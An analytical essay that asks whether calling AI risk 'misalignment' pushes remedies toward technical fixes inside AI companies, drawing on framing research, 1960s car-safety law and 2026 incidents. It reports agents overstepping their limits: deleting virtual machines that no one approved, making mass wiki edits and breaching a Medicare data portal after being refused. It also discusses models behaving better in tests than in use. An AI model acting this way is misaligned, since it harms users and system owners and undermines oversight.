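# Does Describing AI Risk as Misalignment Steer Remedies Toward Technical Fixes Inside AI Companies?

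## What are misalignment, in-house fixes and external constraints?

AI researchers call a model misaligned when it pursues objectives that its developers or users did not intend. The term comes from technical research but now also appears in company incident reports and the press. Critics object to what they call a misalignment framing, which describes AI harm mainly as the result of a model's wrong objectives, because they think it leaves the remedy to the companies that built the model. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) repeats a version of this criticism from the researchers Gebru and Torres, who argue that describing "misaligned" AI as a danger to human survival helps developers evade accountability.

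Some people want to restrain AI companies because they fear misalignment. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction, holds that "the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether" until somebody solves the alignment problem. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) quotes this statement as evidence that even prominent opponents of AI development treat alignment as the central solution.

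### Misalignment, misuse and structural risk

Suppose a company wants a chatbot that gives honest advice and trains it on ratings from people who try it out. People tend to rate praise highly. The finished chatbot then tells a man that his hopeless business plan is excellent. Neither the company nor the man wanted this, but the training rewarded approval, so the model learned to win it.

The same kind of failure does more harm when the model is an agent, which carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision. OpenAI saw a case inside the company with GPT-5.6, a family of models it released in July 2026. According to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*, a user approved the removal of three named virtual machines (computers simulated in software). When the agent could not find them, it chose three different machines without asking, stopped the processes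 running there and deleted the workspaces, possibly along with unsaved work, before the user objected. OpenAI acknowledged in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, that GPT-5.6 goes beyond the user's intent more often than its predecessor did, though still rarely.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, contains 44 cases of agents acting clearly against a user's intention. Most come from METR's own tests and Anthropic's published reports on its own models. METR cannot rule out much worse incidents that companies missed or did not report.

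Some harmful errors don't count as misalignment. GPT-5.6 also wiped the home directories of a few users when it tried to redirect a temporary folder and got the command wrong. OpenAI called this an "honest mistake", according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) call a system misaligned if it knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and mistaken if it does not realize that harm will follow. They acknowledge using "knowingly" very broadly, so that it covers even an instinctive bias left over from training. This distinction is hard to apply to the virtual machines, because an outsider can hardly tell what the agent "knew" about the three it picked. That case still counts as misalignment under the plainer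 definition, an objective that nobody intended, because the user wanted three particular machines removed and the agent behaved as if any three would do.

Großmann cautions that a harmful outcome does not by itself show that a model was misaligned, because an aligned system can cause harm by accident. A misaligned system may also never cause harm. Unless someone specifies the intended behavior in advance, people can call almost any bad result "unintended" afterwards.

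Misuse is harm that a person intends. A hacker who has a model help attack a power station is misusing it, though the model may be working exactly as designed (*The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025). *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) calls a system aligned in the narrow sense if it tries to do what its designers or users want. Better alignment does not necessarily help prevent misuse, because a system that faithfully serves its users will also serve malicious ones.

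Structural risk is harm that competition or institutions produce, often without anyone intending it or any machine malfunctioning. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, proposed the idea because explanations based on misuse or accidents tend to consider only the last step before the harm, which is the person who abused the technology or the machine that failed. Their main example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake and that Uber's engineers had deliberately turned off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit. Zwetsloot and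 Dafoe grant that more or better engineers might have helped, but the pressure would have remained.

Shah and colleagues note that real cases mix the causes their scheme separates. They still leave structural risks out of their plan, because such risks often call for new norms or institutions and are much harder for a developer to address. They describe technical work as half of the picture and effective governance as its complement.

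### Who decides how a model is trained, tested and released

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and the few companies that train such models are called frontier companies. Training starts with a very large network of numerical connections, called weights, and an enormous stock of text, images and other data. The network predicts a piece of the data, an algorithm compares the prediction with the actual data and adjusts the weights, and the cycle repeats on thousands of specialized chips. A second phase, post-training, teaches the model to answer questions, follow instructions and refuse some requests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch in the hundreds of millions of dollars. It also notes that recent gains have come increasingly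 from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use, so outsiders can infer less about a model from the size of its first training run than they once could.

The company decides almost everything at this stage, including which data to use, how much computing power to use and what behavior to reward. OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.6 on public internet data, material from partners and information from its users and trainers.

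The company then tests the model, mostly under rules it has written itself. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, a document setting out how the company will test its models for dangerous abilities and respond to the results. Under its own framework, OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models "High" for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, one level below "Critical", and added safeguards to match. Before release, staff also had the new flagship model rewrite the last reply in past conversations with GPT-5.5, and labeled the new replies automatically. From this OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 of every 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy. Outside experts helped search for weaknesses, but OpenAI decided what counted as passing.

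It is not always clear whether the company or the government decides on a model's release. In June 2026 the Trump administration pushed OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 at first only to entities that the government had approved. Government experts tested the model at what was then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and OpenAI launched it to the public in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given permission for the launch. A White House official denied this, citing a June 2 executive order that bars mandatory federal licensing, and said that the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies".

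Companies also largely decide what the public hears when something goes wrong. From mid-May 2026, OpenAI's agents reportedly made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki. OpenAI learned of the edits but did not announce them, reasoning that the episode resembled others it had already described. After outside researchers documented the edits, the company said it had historically treated misalignment "largely as a research question", a matter for publications. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints the statement in full. OpenAI promised a framework for reporting such incidents, but Fortune (2026) found safety researchers who doubted that a voluntary one would be enough.

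### Where outside limits can act

An external constraint is a limit that someone outside the company can impose or enforce. Such limits can take hold at four places.

| Where the limit acts | Example | Who enforces it | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A cap on the computing power that may go into one model | A government, or several under a treaty | Before the model exists |
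| Release | An order to withdraw a model or restrict who may use it | A ministry or regulator | Before or after launch |
| Liability | A judgment that makes a developer pay for data its agent destroyed | A court, when someone sues | After the harm, though the prospect can change conduct earlier |
| Market structure | An order that a cloud company sell its stake in a model developer | A competition authority | At any time |

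The mildest training limits use a compute threshold, an amount of computation, such as 10^26 operations, above which extra duties apply. The most severe is a pause, a halt to training more capable models, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wants. A limit on training is the only one of the four that can keep a dangerous model from existing. It also has to be applied with the least evidence about the particular model, since there is nothing yet to test.

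Limits on release already have a precedent. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic disabled two of its most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all users after the US government ordered it to suspend access for anyone who was not a US national. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government did not publish the order and that, according to Anthropic, the order cited national security authorities.

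Liability lets a company train and release what it likes but makes it pay for the harm that results. If an AI agent defaced a wiki, for example, the wiki's owner could sue the developer for the cost of cleaning up. A company that expects such lawsuits has a reason to spend money on prevention, and the government doesn't have to specify what kind. That incentive is stronger when victims can trace the harm to the developer and prove their case.

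Remedies that change market structure come closest to addressing the pressure that Zwetsloot and Dafoe found behind the Uber crash, because they change who competes with whom and who profits from moving fast. But it is uncertain whether they would help or hurt. Breaking up a dominant company might weaken its influence over politicians and customers, but it might also add rivals to a race in which each company cuts corners to keep up.

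### What companies can do for themselves

An in-house fix is a remedy that a developer designs, carries out and judges for itself. Most such fixes come from alignment research, the technical work of making models pursue intended objectives or detecting when they do not. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call this research leading AI companies' main contribution to making future, more general AI safe, and they also consider good governance essential.

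The most common fix is retraining the model on feedback. People compare pairs of its answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and training pushes the first model toward answers that the second scores highly. Some developers replace part of the human judgment with written principles. Either way, the score only approximates what people want, as with the flattering chatbot. Großmann cites an experiment by Gao and colleagues in which optimizing harder for such a score first improved performance by the true standard and then made it worse.

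Developers test how models behave to find problems before users do. They check whether a model can do dangerous things, such as finding flaws in software, and have testers known as red teams try to trick it into misbehaving. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of chip time to search automatically for prompts that would defeat GPT-5.6's safeguards. However, a model may behave better in tests than in use. Großmann reports that Deckenbach and colleagues trained models on texts describing how safety evaluations work, and that the models then refused harmful requests more often on safety benchmarks.

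After release, other programs continue to monitor the model's inputs, answers and actions, and either block a suspicious action or flag it for later review. Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security, treating the model as an untrusted insider and restricting what it can access in case training has failed. They also warn against training the model on a monitor's verdicts, which might teach it to hide bad behavior instead of stopping it.

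Interpretability research tries to work out what a model is computing from its internal activity, which could expose a bad objective that doesn't show in its answers. Some products already use a modest version of this. Two of the GPT-5.6 models run with classifiers that monitor their internal activity on sensitive subjects and can stop an unsafe answer while the model is still writing it.

### Where the line blurs

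External constraints and in-house fixes often occur together. The government's order against Anthropic was clearly an external constraint, and it ended when the company made an in-house fix by adding safeguards to its models, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

A law can set up the same division of labor from the start. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, leaves frontier companies to design and carry out their own risk management, but requires them to disclose it and gives public bodies the power to check their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this arrangement on the ground that the companies hold much of the technical expertise. The law therefore imposes the obligation, but the companies decide most of its content. How far such a law constrains a company depends on whether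 anyone else can reject the company's plan or its assessment of its own model.

The line also blurs in the other direction, when a nominally voluntary step is hard to refuse. In August 2026 the White House finalized a framework for testing frontier models, which CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* describes as voluntary. Strict licensing would require a public authority's permission to train or release a model, and the June executive order rules that out. Yet Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, already calls the framework a licensing system in practice. As of mid-October the administration had not published it, and outsiders could not tell which models it covered.

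## Why would the word misalignment favor fixes made inside companies?

Critics of the misalignment framing assume that how people describe a harm affects the remedy they favor. Research on political communication supports a version of this idea. *Framing* (Entman, 1993), its best-known statement, defines framing as picking out some parts of a subject and making them more noticeable, in a way that promotes a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. Entman's example was American news about the Cold War. Reporters treated certain civil wars abroad as problems, traced them to communist rebels, condemned the rebels for atheistic aggression and commended American support for the other side. A reader who accepted the problem, the cause and the moral judgment had little reason to question the remedy.

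Entman thought that what a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American politicians and journalists argued over only two remedies, attacking Iraq soon or trying sanctions first. Almost nobody prominent argued for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, and journalists did not treat the idea as news, so it gained few supporters. Entman also cited the sociologist William Gamson's point that a frame gains power once it has a widely accepted name, such as "affirmative action", because listeners may distrust or misunderstand anyone who uses another term.

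He also cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not show that readers adopted it, since they bring their own beliefs to what they read. Critics of alignment sometimes forget this.

In *Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas* (Political Science Quarterly, 1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone described how people in politics compete to explain a harm. *Developing Causal Stories*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, lists her four kinds of explanation: accidental, intentional, mechanical and inadvertent. A hurricane is an accident, whereas a company that knowingly pollutes to save money causes harm intentionally. A mechanical cause works through something that carries out another's will, such as a machine, and an inadvertent cause is a deliberate act with consequences nobody wanted. Most accounts of misalignment fit the inadvertent kind, because the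 company trained the model on purpose but got an objective it did not intend. The company is then less to blame than if it had intended the harm, but more than if the harm were an accident.

Industries have long understood that such explanations matter. In *Political Language, Causal Stories, and Pesticide Regulation*, Kiel and Nownes describe how the Tobacco Institute, the cigarette makers' lobby, suggested that smokers were risk-takers whose other habits might explain their lung cancer. Pesticide manufacturers, who lost their sheltered position in Washington in the 1980s, likewise developed a new causal story to fend off regulation.

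### Drivers, cars and the laws of 1966

American car safety shows that a change of diagnosis can accompany a change of remedy. Until the 1960s, safety campaigns dealt with roads and drivers and largely ignored the vehicle. Weingroff (2021) notes in *A Moment in Time*, a history published by the Federal Highway Administration, that car manufacturers supported these campaigns for decades while making cars bigger and faster. Ford advertised safety features in 1956, but the model sold poorly and the industry dropped safety from its sales pitches. Safety advocates often called the driver "the nut behind the wheel". According to the Berkeley Media Studies Group (2004), which works on public health, this focus on individual behavior directed resources toward making drivers safer, with disappointing results.

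In *The American Automobile Designed for Death?* (1958), Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, asked which avoidable causes contributed to deaths and injuries, rather than what caused accidents. He pointed out that most crashes consist of two collisions. The car hits something, and then the people inside hit the steering wheel or the dashboard, or fly out through a door that has burst open. Drivers will always make some mistakes, but a manufacturer can design a steering column that does not crush the driver's chest. Nader concluded that the federal government should set minimum design standards. He did not expect competition to make cars safer, because a manufacturer that spent money on safety would lose sales to a rival that spent it on tail fins.

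Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out in November 1965, and President Johnson signed two safety laws the following September. The laws let the federal government set standards for vehicles and highways, and manufacturers added headrests, energy-absorbing steering wheels and shatter-resistant windshields. By 1970 death rates were falling, according to the CDC's *Motor-Vehicle Safety* (1999). *Redefining Risks and Redistributing Responsibilities* (2004), a study of this debate and a later one over air bags, concludes that whoever controlled the definition of risk had an advantage in choosing the solution and deciding who was responsible for it.

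Other events helped the new diagnosis, though. General Motors had hired private detectives to discredit Nader, and after two men followed him into a Senate office building, the committee's chief counsel told its chairman that a strong safety bill was virtually certain to pass. Fatality rates had also been rising for five years. The older diagnosis was partly right, too. The CDC also credits changes in behavior, such as the rise in safety belt use from about 11 percent in 1981 to 68 percent in 1997, which followed state laws requiring belts.

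The Nader example is also awkward for critics of the misalignment framing. Nader blamed the product, and the result was outside regulation. People who worry about misalignment also blame the product, so why would they end up with remedies inside the company?

One reason is that people who talk about a model's objectives describe something more like a driver than a car. The model has aims and makes bad choices, and its makers can train it to behave better. The other reason is that rules for car safety are easier to write. Nader could point to an exhibition car, built by a Cornell laboratory, with more than 60 safety features, and he argued that manufacturers could fix most of the known defects with existing engineering. Regulators could therefore write a standard for steering wheels. Nobody can yet write an equivalent standard for a model's objectives, so a legislature that wants aligned models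 has to leave much of the content of its rules to the companies, as California did in SB 53.

### The argument step by step

No single critic states the whole argument, but together their claims make a chain:

1. AI does harm because the model has the wrong objectives.
2. The cure is to change the model, or to inspect it for bad objectives.
3. Only a company with the model, the computing power and the specialist staff can do that.
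4. The company's own tests therefore define success.
5. A model that passes the tests is fit for release.

In *The Artificiality of Alignment*, the computer scientist Jessica Dai begins with a definition by Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work at OpenAI: an AI is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. She argues that this definition makes alignment a problem that engineers can at least partly solve. The method they have used most is retraining on people's preferences. OpenAI and Anthropic both aimed for answers that were helpful, harmless and honest. Dai points out that customers want the same qualities in a chatbot, and that product designers were collecting people's preferences in focus groups long before AI companies did. She concludes that "alignment work often turns into product development in disguise".

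She adds that such training may only change how a chatbot sounds. When she asked ChatGPT and Claude to describe a female Asian student whose name began with M, one invented a "Mei Ling" and the other a "Mei Chen", both shy and studious. A single request to two chatbots that are now old proves little about alignment methods in general, but it illustrates her worry that training can remove offensive words but leave the stereotype.

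*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reviews 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and finds that 79 percent neither defined nor described what they meant by values. In 82 percent, preferences stood in for values, and 91 percent did not identify the people whose values the model should follow. If researchers leave these questions open, whoever chooses the raters and writes their instructions answers them in practice, and so defines success. The figures are rough, since the review's annotators agreed on whether a paper defined values only about three-quarters of the time. The sample is also limited to papers that cite four influential works by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind, so the results describe research in the companies' tradition better than the field as a whole.

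The same work gives an example of the end of the chain. The European Parliament uses Anthropic's models to open its archives to readers. It reportedly chose them because Anthropic said that training them on written principles made them value-aligned, although no independent party had evaluated the method. This is one case, and the account comes from earlier work by one of the paper's co-authors, but it shows how a company's description of its own training can replace an outside test. The Parliament was a customer, though, and could have asked for an evaluation before buying.

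Other critics focus more on the moral judgment in the framing. Aaron Snoswell, writing in The Conversation before Britain's 2023 AI safety summit, objected that talk of alignment presents AI companies as guardians who protect the public from rogue machines, even though they build those machines. Gebru and Torres make a similar criticism about accountability.

Critics who draw on Marx attack the premise that the model is the source of the harm. They call it a misconception that AI acts on a will of its own, that its development has escaped human control, or that better algorithms or better ethics could fix the problem. People have long attributed intentions to machines they do not understand, from factory engines to home computers. In the critics' view, a small number of executives and officials do control AI, including the pace of its development, and everyone else has no say. The argument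 is persuasive about who decides to train and release models, but less so about what the models then do, since OpenAI's executives presumably did not want an agent to delete the wrong virtual machines.

### What the critics would put in its place

The critics agree more about what is wrong than about how to fix it. Dai says that she is not asking OpenAI or Anthropic to stop, and that alignment research is worth doing. She wants the public to debate which decisions it should hand to algorithms at all, and to draw on historians, sociologists and activists who have studied how institutions change. Snoswell wants public debate and democratic institutions to set the rules, starting with harms that already exist, such as exploitative labor and misappropriated data. He doubts that a company meets this demand by collecting feedback from a wider group of people.

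The Marxian critics want citizens to be able to refuse. They point to San Francisco, where protests in 2022 stopped the police from deploying armed robots. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, several of whose authors work at Google Research or Google DeepMind, makes the much milder recommendation that alignment researchers say whose values they mean and learn from anthropology and psychology. Companies could do all of this without giving up any control over training or release.

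Critics of the framing don't necessarily favor external constraints. Snoswell and the Marxian critics support them in general terms, but Dai leaves the question partly open. None of them drafts a rule that a regulator could enforce.

### Where the chain is weak

Whether the model's objectives are the cause depends largely on what counts as a cause, as the later history of road safety shows. Hauer (2019), in *Crash Causation Studies*, discusses an American investigation that counted a factor as a cause only if it was substandard and the crash would not have happened without it. Under that definition, 92.6 percent of crashes had a human cause. The investigation left out anything that made crashes likelier or deadlier without being substandard, such as an unforgiving road that met the standards of its day.

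Explanations of AI incidents face the same problem. When the GPT-5.6 agent deleted the wrong virtual machines, its choice of machines was an obvious cause. Someone had also given it the power to delete them without asking, but few people will call that substandard if it is normal practice. Dai argues more generally that the catastrophes people fear require somebody to decide beforehand that AI systems should control money, power grids or important decisions.

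Even if the model is the cause, changing it may not be the best remedy. The crash investigators warned, in a passage that Hauer reproduces, that classifying a factor as human did not mean that changing drivers' behavior would be the most cost-effective remedy. Many people drew that sort of conclusion anyway. Braun and Randell (2020) describe how advocates of self-driving cars cite the claim that human error causes 93 percent of crashes as a reason to replace drivers with computers. The diagnosis again favors a product that companies want to sell, which is close to Dai's complaint about alignment.

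Nader's idea of the second collision suggests another approach to AI, in which designers expect some errors from the model and limit the damage, for example by making an agent ask before it deletes anything. This moves the remedy outside the model, but the company usually still builds the limits, and Shah and colleagues included them in Google DeepMind's own plan. The remedy moves beyond the company's control only when someone outside can require or check the limits.

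The critics' stronger argument is that only companies can do the work. Retraining a frontier model requires its weights, which a company can withhold from everyone else. But outsiders can do part of the work, including inspection, if someone pays them and gives them access. The government tested GPT-5.6 before its public release, and Britain's AI Security Institute has a £15 million project that funds alignment research.

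Access can make outside researchers reluctant to criticize companies publicly, however, as Nader found with the crash researchers of the 1950s. Private laboratories had made great advances in crash protection for less than $5 million, but they needed good relations with the manufacturers to continue. He wrote that most of their investigators kept their "private disgust" with the industry out of public view. An outside evaluator of a closed frontier model may depend on the company even more heavily, because nobody can buy the model and test it independently, as the crash researchers could with a car.

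The word misalignment has little effect on the steps about testing and release. Companies set their own pass marks because, in most places, no public authority does, and they would still do so if everybody described the danger as misuse. The more a person fears misalignment, the less a passed test should reassure them, since a model may behave better in tests than in use.

The charge that the framing helps companies avoid blame looks even weaker given the history of other industries. Car manufacturers supported campaigns about drivers, and cigarette makers suggested that smokers' other habits explained their cancer. Both shifted blame from the product to the customer. An AI company doing the same would blame misuse, saying that its model worked as designed and a malicious user did the harm. By that comparison, a company that admits its model is misaligned has admitted to selling a defective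 product. It may still benefit if the public sees the defect as a scientific mystery that only the company can solve, rather than something it should have fixed before the sale.

### The missing belief about whether misalignment can be solved

The argument is weakest in the step from diagnosis to remedy. Entman noted that a frame need not include all four parts, and the misalignment framing often comes without a settled remedy. People who agree that models may have dangerous objectives reach very different conclusions about what to do, depending on how hard they think the problem is.

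| What someone believes about misalignment | Remedy that follows | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies can solve it while they go on building | More alignment research | Mainly the companies, perhaps with public money |
| Somebody can solve it, but more slowly than companies are building | A pause or a limit on training until the research catches up | Governments, if companies will not stop by themselves |
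| Nobody can solve it | A permanent ban on some models, or on giving them certain powers | Governments |

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute belongs in the middle row. The 2023 open letter that the Marxian critics mainly target called for both a six-month pause and more public funding for alignment research.

The view in the bottom row also has defenders. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* reports the argument of the philosopher Marcus Arvan, who calls alignment a "quixotic and potentially dangerous fantasy". He reasons that researchers see only a finite amount of a model's behavior, and that infinitely many misaligned patterns would fit what they have seen but diverge later. The same objection could apply to any prediction from limited evidence, including predictions about people, so the argument works better as a warning about the limits of testing than as proof that alignment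 work is hopeless. Still, someone who accepts it has no reason to leave the remedy to the companies' alignment teams.

Someone who sees AI risk as misalignment must also believe that the problem can be solved in the time available and that stopping is not a realistic choice before they will favor fixes made inside companies. OpenAI has expressed both beliefs. Dai quotes its argument that it would be risky and difficult to stop the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that "we have to get it right". Its plan for "superalignment", which Snoswell criticizes, was to build an AI about as capable as a person and have it help with alignment research. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear of misaligned AI, has called alignment "a technical problem", which makes a solution sound attainable but leaves open who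 will find it first.

These beliefs favor the companies more than the word itself does, and people who fear misalignment can challenge them as readily as people who dismiss it. The critics have a stronger point about what both sides leave out. Someone who wants to fix the model and someone who wants to stop it are still arguing about the model, much as the American debate in 1990 was between war and sanctions. A person could follow that argument closely and never ask who owns the companies, how they treat the people who label their data, or whether a court or hospital should use an algorithm for a particular decision at all.

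## Is safety a property of the model?

The case for in-house fixes assumes that a model can be safe or unsafe in itself. In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rejected that assumption. They argued that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing who is using it, where and for what.

Their main example is phishing, in which criminals send emails that trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. In small tests of their own, Narayanan and Kapoor found that language models could write persuasive phishing emails tailored to a particular person. But the text of such an email can look ordinary, such as a warning about an urgent deadline with a request to click on a link. The harm lies in the page behind the link, which is not shown to the model. The only way to make a model refuse to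 write phishing emails is to make it refuse to write any emails, which would also prevent its use for honest marketing.

They made the same point about disinformation and biological weapons. Someone who wants to mislead the public can have a model accurately summarize true news stories, then add the misleading context separately. Someone trying to grow a dangerous germ would mostly ask about ordinary laboratory biology, so preventing a model from ever helping would require it to refuse all bioengineering requests. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubted that the information mattered much, because it was already online and the laboratory work was the hard part. That claim was easier to believe in 2024 than now, when OpenAI rates its GPT-5.6 models "High" for biological and chemical risk.

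Narayanan and Kapoor recommended putting most defenses where attackers use a model's output. Email scanners and lists of blocked web addresses catch phishing whether a person or a model wrote it. A company that hosts a model can also review accounts after the fact, which is easier than judging a single request because one account may have made hundreds of them. Narayanan and Kapoor would require every host to monitor for misuse and report it. They also wanted outsiders to lead the search for dangerous abilities. Developers have a reason not to look, because a developer that finds its model can help run a cyberattack, and has no way to prevent this, must admit that it is releasing the model anyway.

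Narayanan and Kapoor think the belief that safety belongs to the model survives because it is convenient. If it were true, companies could decide with confidence that a model was ready for release, and would be liable only if their guarantees failed. But the alternative can be convenient for companies too. Opponents of SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models, made a similar argument in 2024 against rules aimed at the model. The alternative would also leave much of the work to email providers, schools and website owners, which Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge is a great burden on the rest of society. They think developers have a moral duty to bear some of that burden, but see no legal way to make them.

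### Which harms depend on the model

The legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures make sense inside the model and others in the surrounding system or where it is used. He thought blanket statements ruling out either kind were unhelpful.

The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted models to refuse to produce content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They wrote mainly about misuse and thought their argument applied less strongly to other failures. They also accepted some crude refusals. A model cannot determine whether the person in a requested nude image has consented, but many developers block all nudes. The two considered that a worthwhile trade-off, since people lose much less from a ban on nudes than from a ban on emails.

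An agent that acts on its own against instructions fits O'Keefe's view better, because nobody is hiding the harmful part from it. When the GPT-5.6 agent deleted the wrong virtual machines, it had the names of the three that the user wanted removed, so better training might have led it to stop and ask. The essay on phishing does not refute the idea that this kind of fault lies in the model. Still, limits on what the agent could delete would have reduced the damage.

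### How safety engineers assess a product

Engineers have studied how a product and its surroundings affect each other since about 1950, when space flight and new weapons made the problem urgent. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) compare this tradition with the methods of frontier AI companies in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*. They call the older approach "downstream" because it assesses a product in the setting where people will use it. Frontier companies work "upstream", testing what a model can do before anyone has settled on a use.

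The same humanoid robot needs different safeguards in different buildings. In a care home it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people most at risk are probably maintenance workers, and the most important safeguard may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they come near it.

Engineers begin with a hazard, a situation that could cause harm, such as a syringe pump running at the wrong rate. They work backward through the human and technical failures that could produce it, down to a sticking valve, and add safeguards until no single failure can cause the hazard. They then write a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the product is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The developer does much of this work because it knows the design. Independent scrutiny usually increases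 with the possible harm, and in many industries outside reviewers do a final check of the safety case before a regulator approves the product.

This tradition also gives reasons to distrust some in-house fixes for AI. A backup helps only if it fails differently from the thing it backs up. McDermid and colleagues point out that two models trained on the same data will probably share weaknesses, so a company that uses one model to guard another may have less protection than it thinks. They also note that safety-critical industries may aim for at most one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. In tests of the frontier models they looked at, attempts to get around the safeguards succeeded tens of percent of the time. They add that whether that rate is acceptable depends on how the model is used, which the companies' frameworks largely leave out.

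McDermid and colleagues don't think the older method can simply take over. One of them had advised on an electric motor meant for several car designs and found it harder to assess than a motor for one specific car. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor. They suggest that model developers share what they learn about typical failures, and that product makers work out what each failure would mean in their product. For example, if a model does worse on conditions unlike its training data, a maker of self-driving cars should ask whether German road signs differ enough from French ones to cause a dangerous turn. They present this as a research program, and parts of it are speculative.

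Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology was much harsher about the companies. In *'Safety Washing' at the AI Safety Summit* (AlgoSoc, 2023), about Britain's 2023 summit, he complained that the methods on offer came mostly from inside technology companies and had "little to do with actual safety engineering". OpenAI was trying to make its models' answers more reliable, but reliable software can still be unsafe. Software becomes dangerous when it is so complex that nobody knows what it should and should not do. Dobbe thought this was true of frontier models by design, and he called a "safe frontier model" an oxymoron.

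He also opposed licensing or certifying such models, because he expected certificates to help companies hide flaws that typically appear only in use. He compared this to the Peanut Corporation of America, which sold contaminated peanuts despite a certification system. When tests found salmonella, its chief executive had staff repeat them until one came back negative, and nine people died. The case is at least as good an argument against letting a company run its own tests, because an inspector who took samples independently might have caught the contamination.

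Dobbe wanted governments to start from the methods of nuclear energy and aviation, and to include people whom AI systems already harm. His claim that the safety risks of complex models had nothing to do with their capabilities is now hard to defend, because an agent that can break into a website is dangerous in a way that a less capable one is not.

### The Medicare data portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, the agent entered a portal run by another, Services Australia, and retrieved both public and non-public data. It was an internal agent without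 the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

The breach happened on June 19. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by August 12, after reviewing billions of past runs, but the company did not email Services Australia until September 10. It sent the email to an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff noticed it the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on September 19.

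People can locate the fault in three places, and each leads to different remedies.

| Where the fault lies | Remedies that follow | Who would act |
|---|---|---|
| The model, which kept going after a site refused it | Retrain it to stop and report back; test for this behavior before staff use it; shelve it if it fails | OpenAI |
| Its permissions and surroundings | Restrict the sites it can reach; require a person's approval for unusual steps; monitor runs as they happen; strengthen the portal | OpenAI for the agent, Services Australia for the portal |
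| The company's duties of testing and disclosure | Outside tests of internal models; a deadline for telling victims; penalties for missing it | Parliament, a regulator and the courts |

These remedies address different problems. Retraining the agent would have done nothing about the twelve weeks Services Australia went without a warning. A deadline for notice would not have kept the agent out of the portal, though having to report a breach might have made OpenAI more careful. Tighter permissions could have stopped the agent without any change to its training, but they would have made it less useful for research on the open internet. A test required only before public release would have come too late, because the model was not public.

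The government's response counts against the idea that the word "misalignment" leads people to fixes inside companies. In the *Terms of Reference* (2026) for its review, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet described the event as "mis-aligned activity" by a non-public model. It then asked about reporting requirements, the obligations of AI companies, the adequacy of existing offences and penalties, and the security of government networks, but not about how OpenAI should retrain the model. This is one case, and an unusual one, because the government was the victim and could pass laws but could not alter OpenAI's model. A customer or an engineer given the same description might think of other remedies.

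### What OpenAI and Australia proposed

OpenAI made its own proposal in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026), a statement by Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer. Lehane conceded that technical work inside individual companies "will not be enough". He described misalignment as a model pursuing an objective "in ways that violate human intent or established boundaries". That definition fits the Medicare case well, since the agent pursued the objective it was given but went wrong in how it did so.

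Lehane wanted the law to require developers to monitor for misaligned behavior and show that they have effective safeguards. He also wanted companies to be required to give "prompt written notice" to any organization whose security a model bypasses without permission during development or evaluation, if the model materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information.

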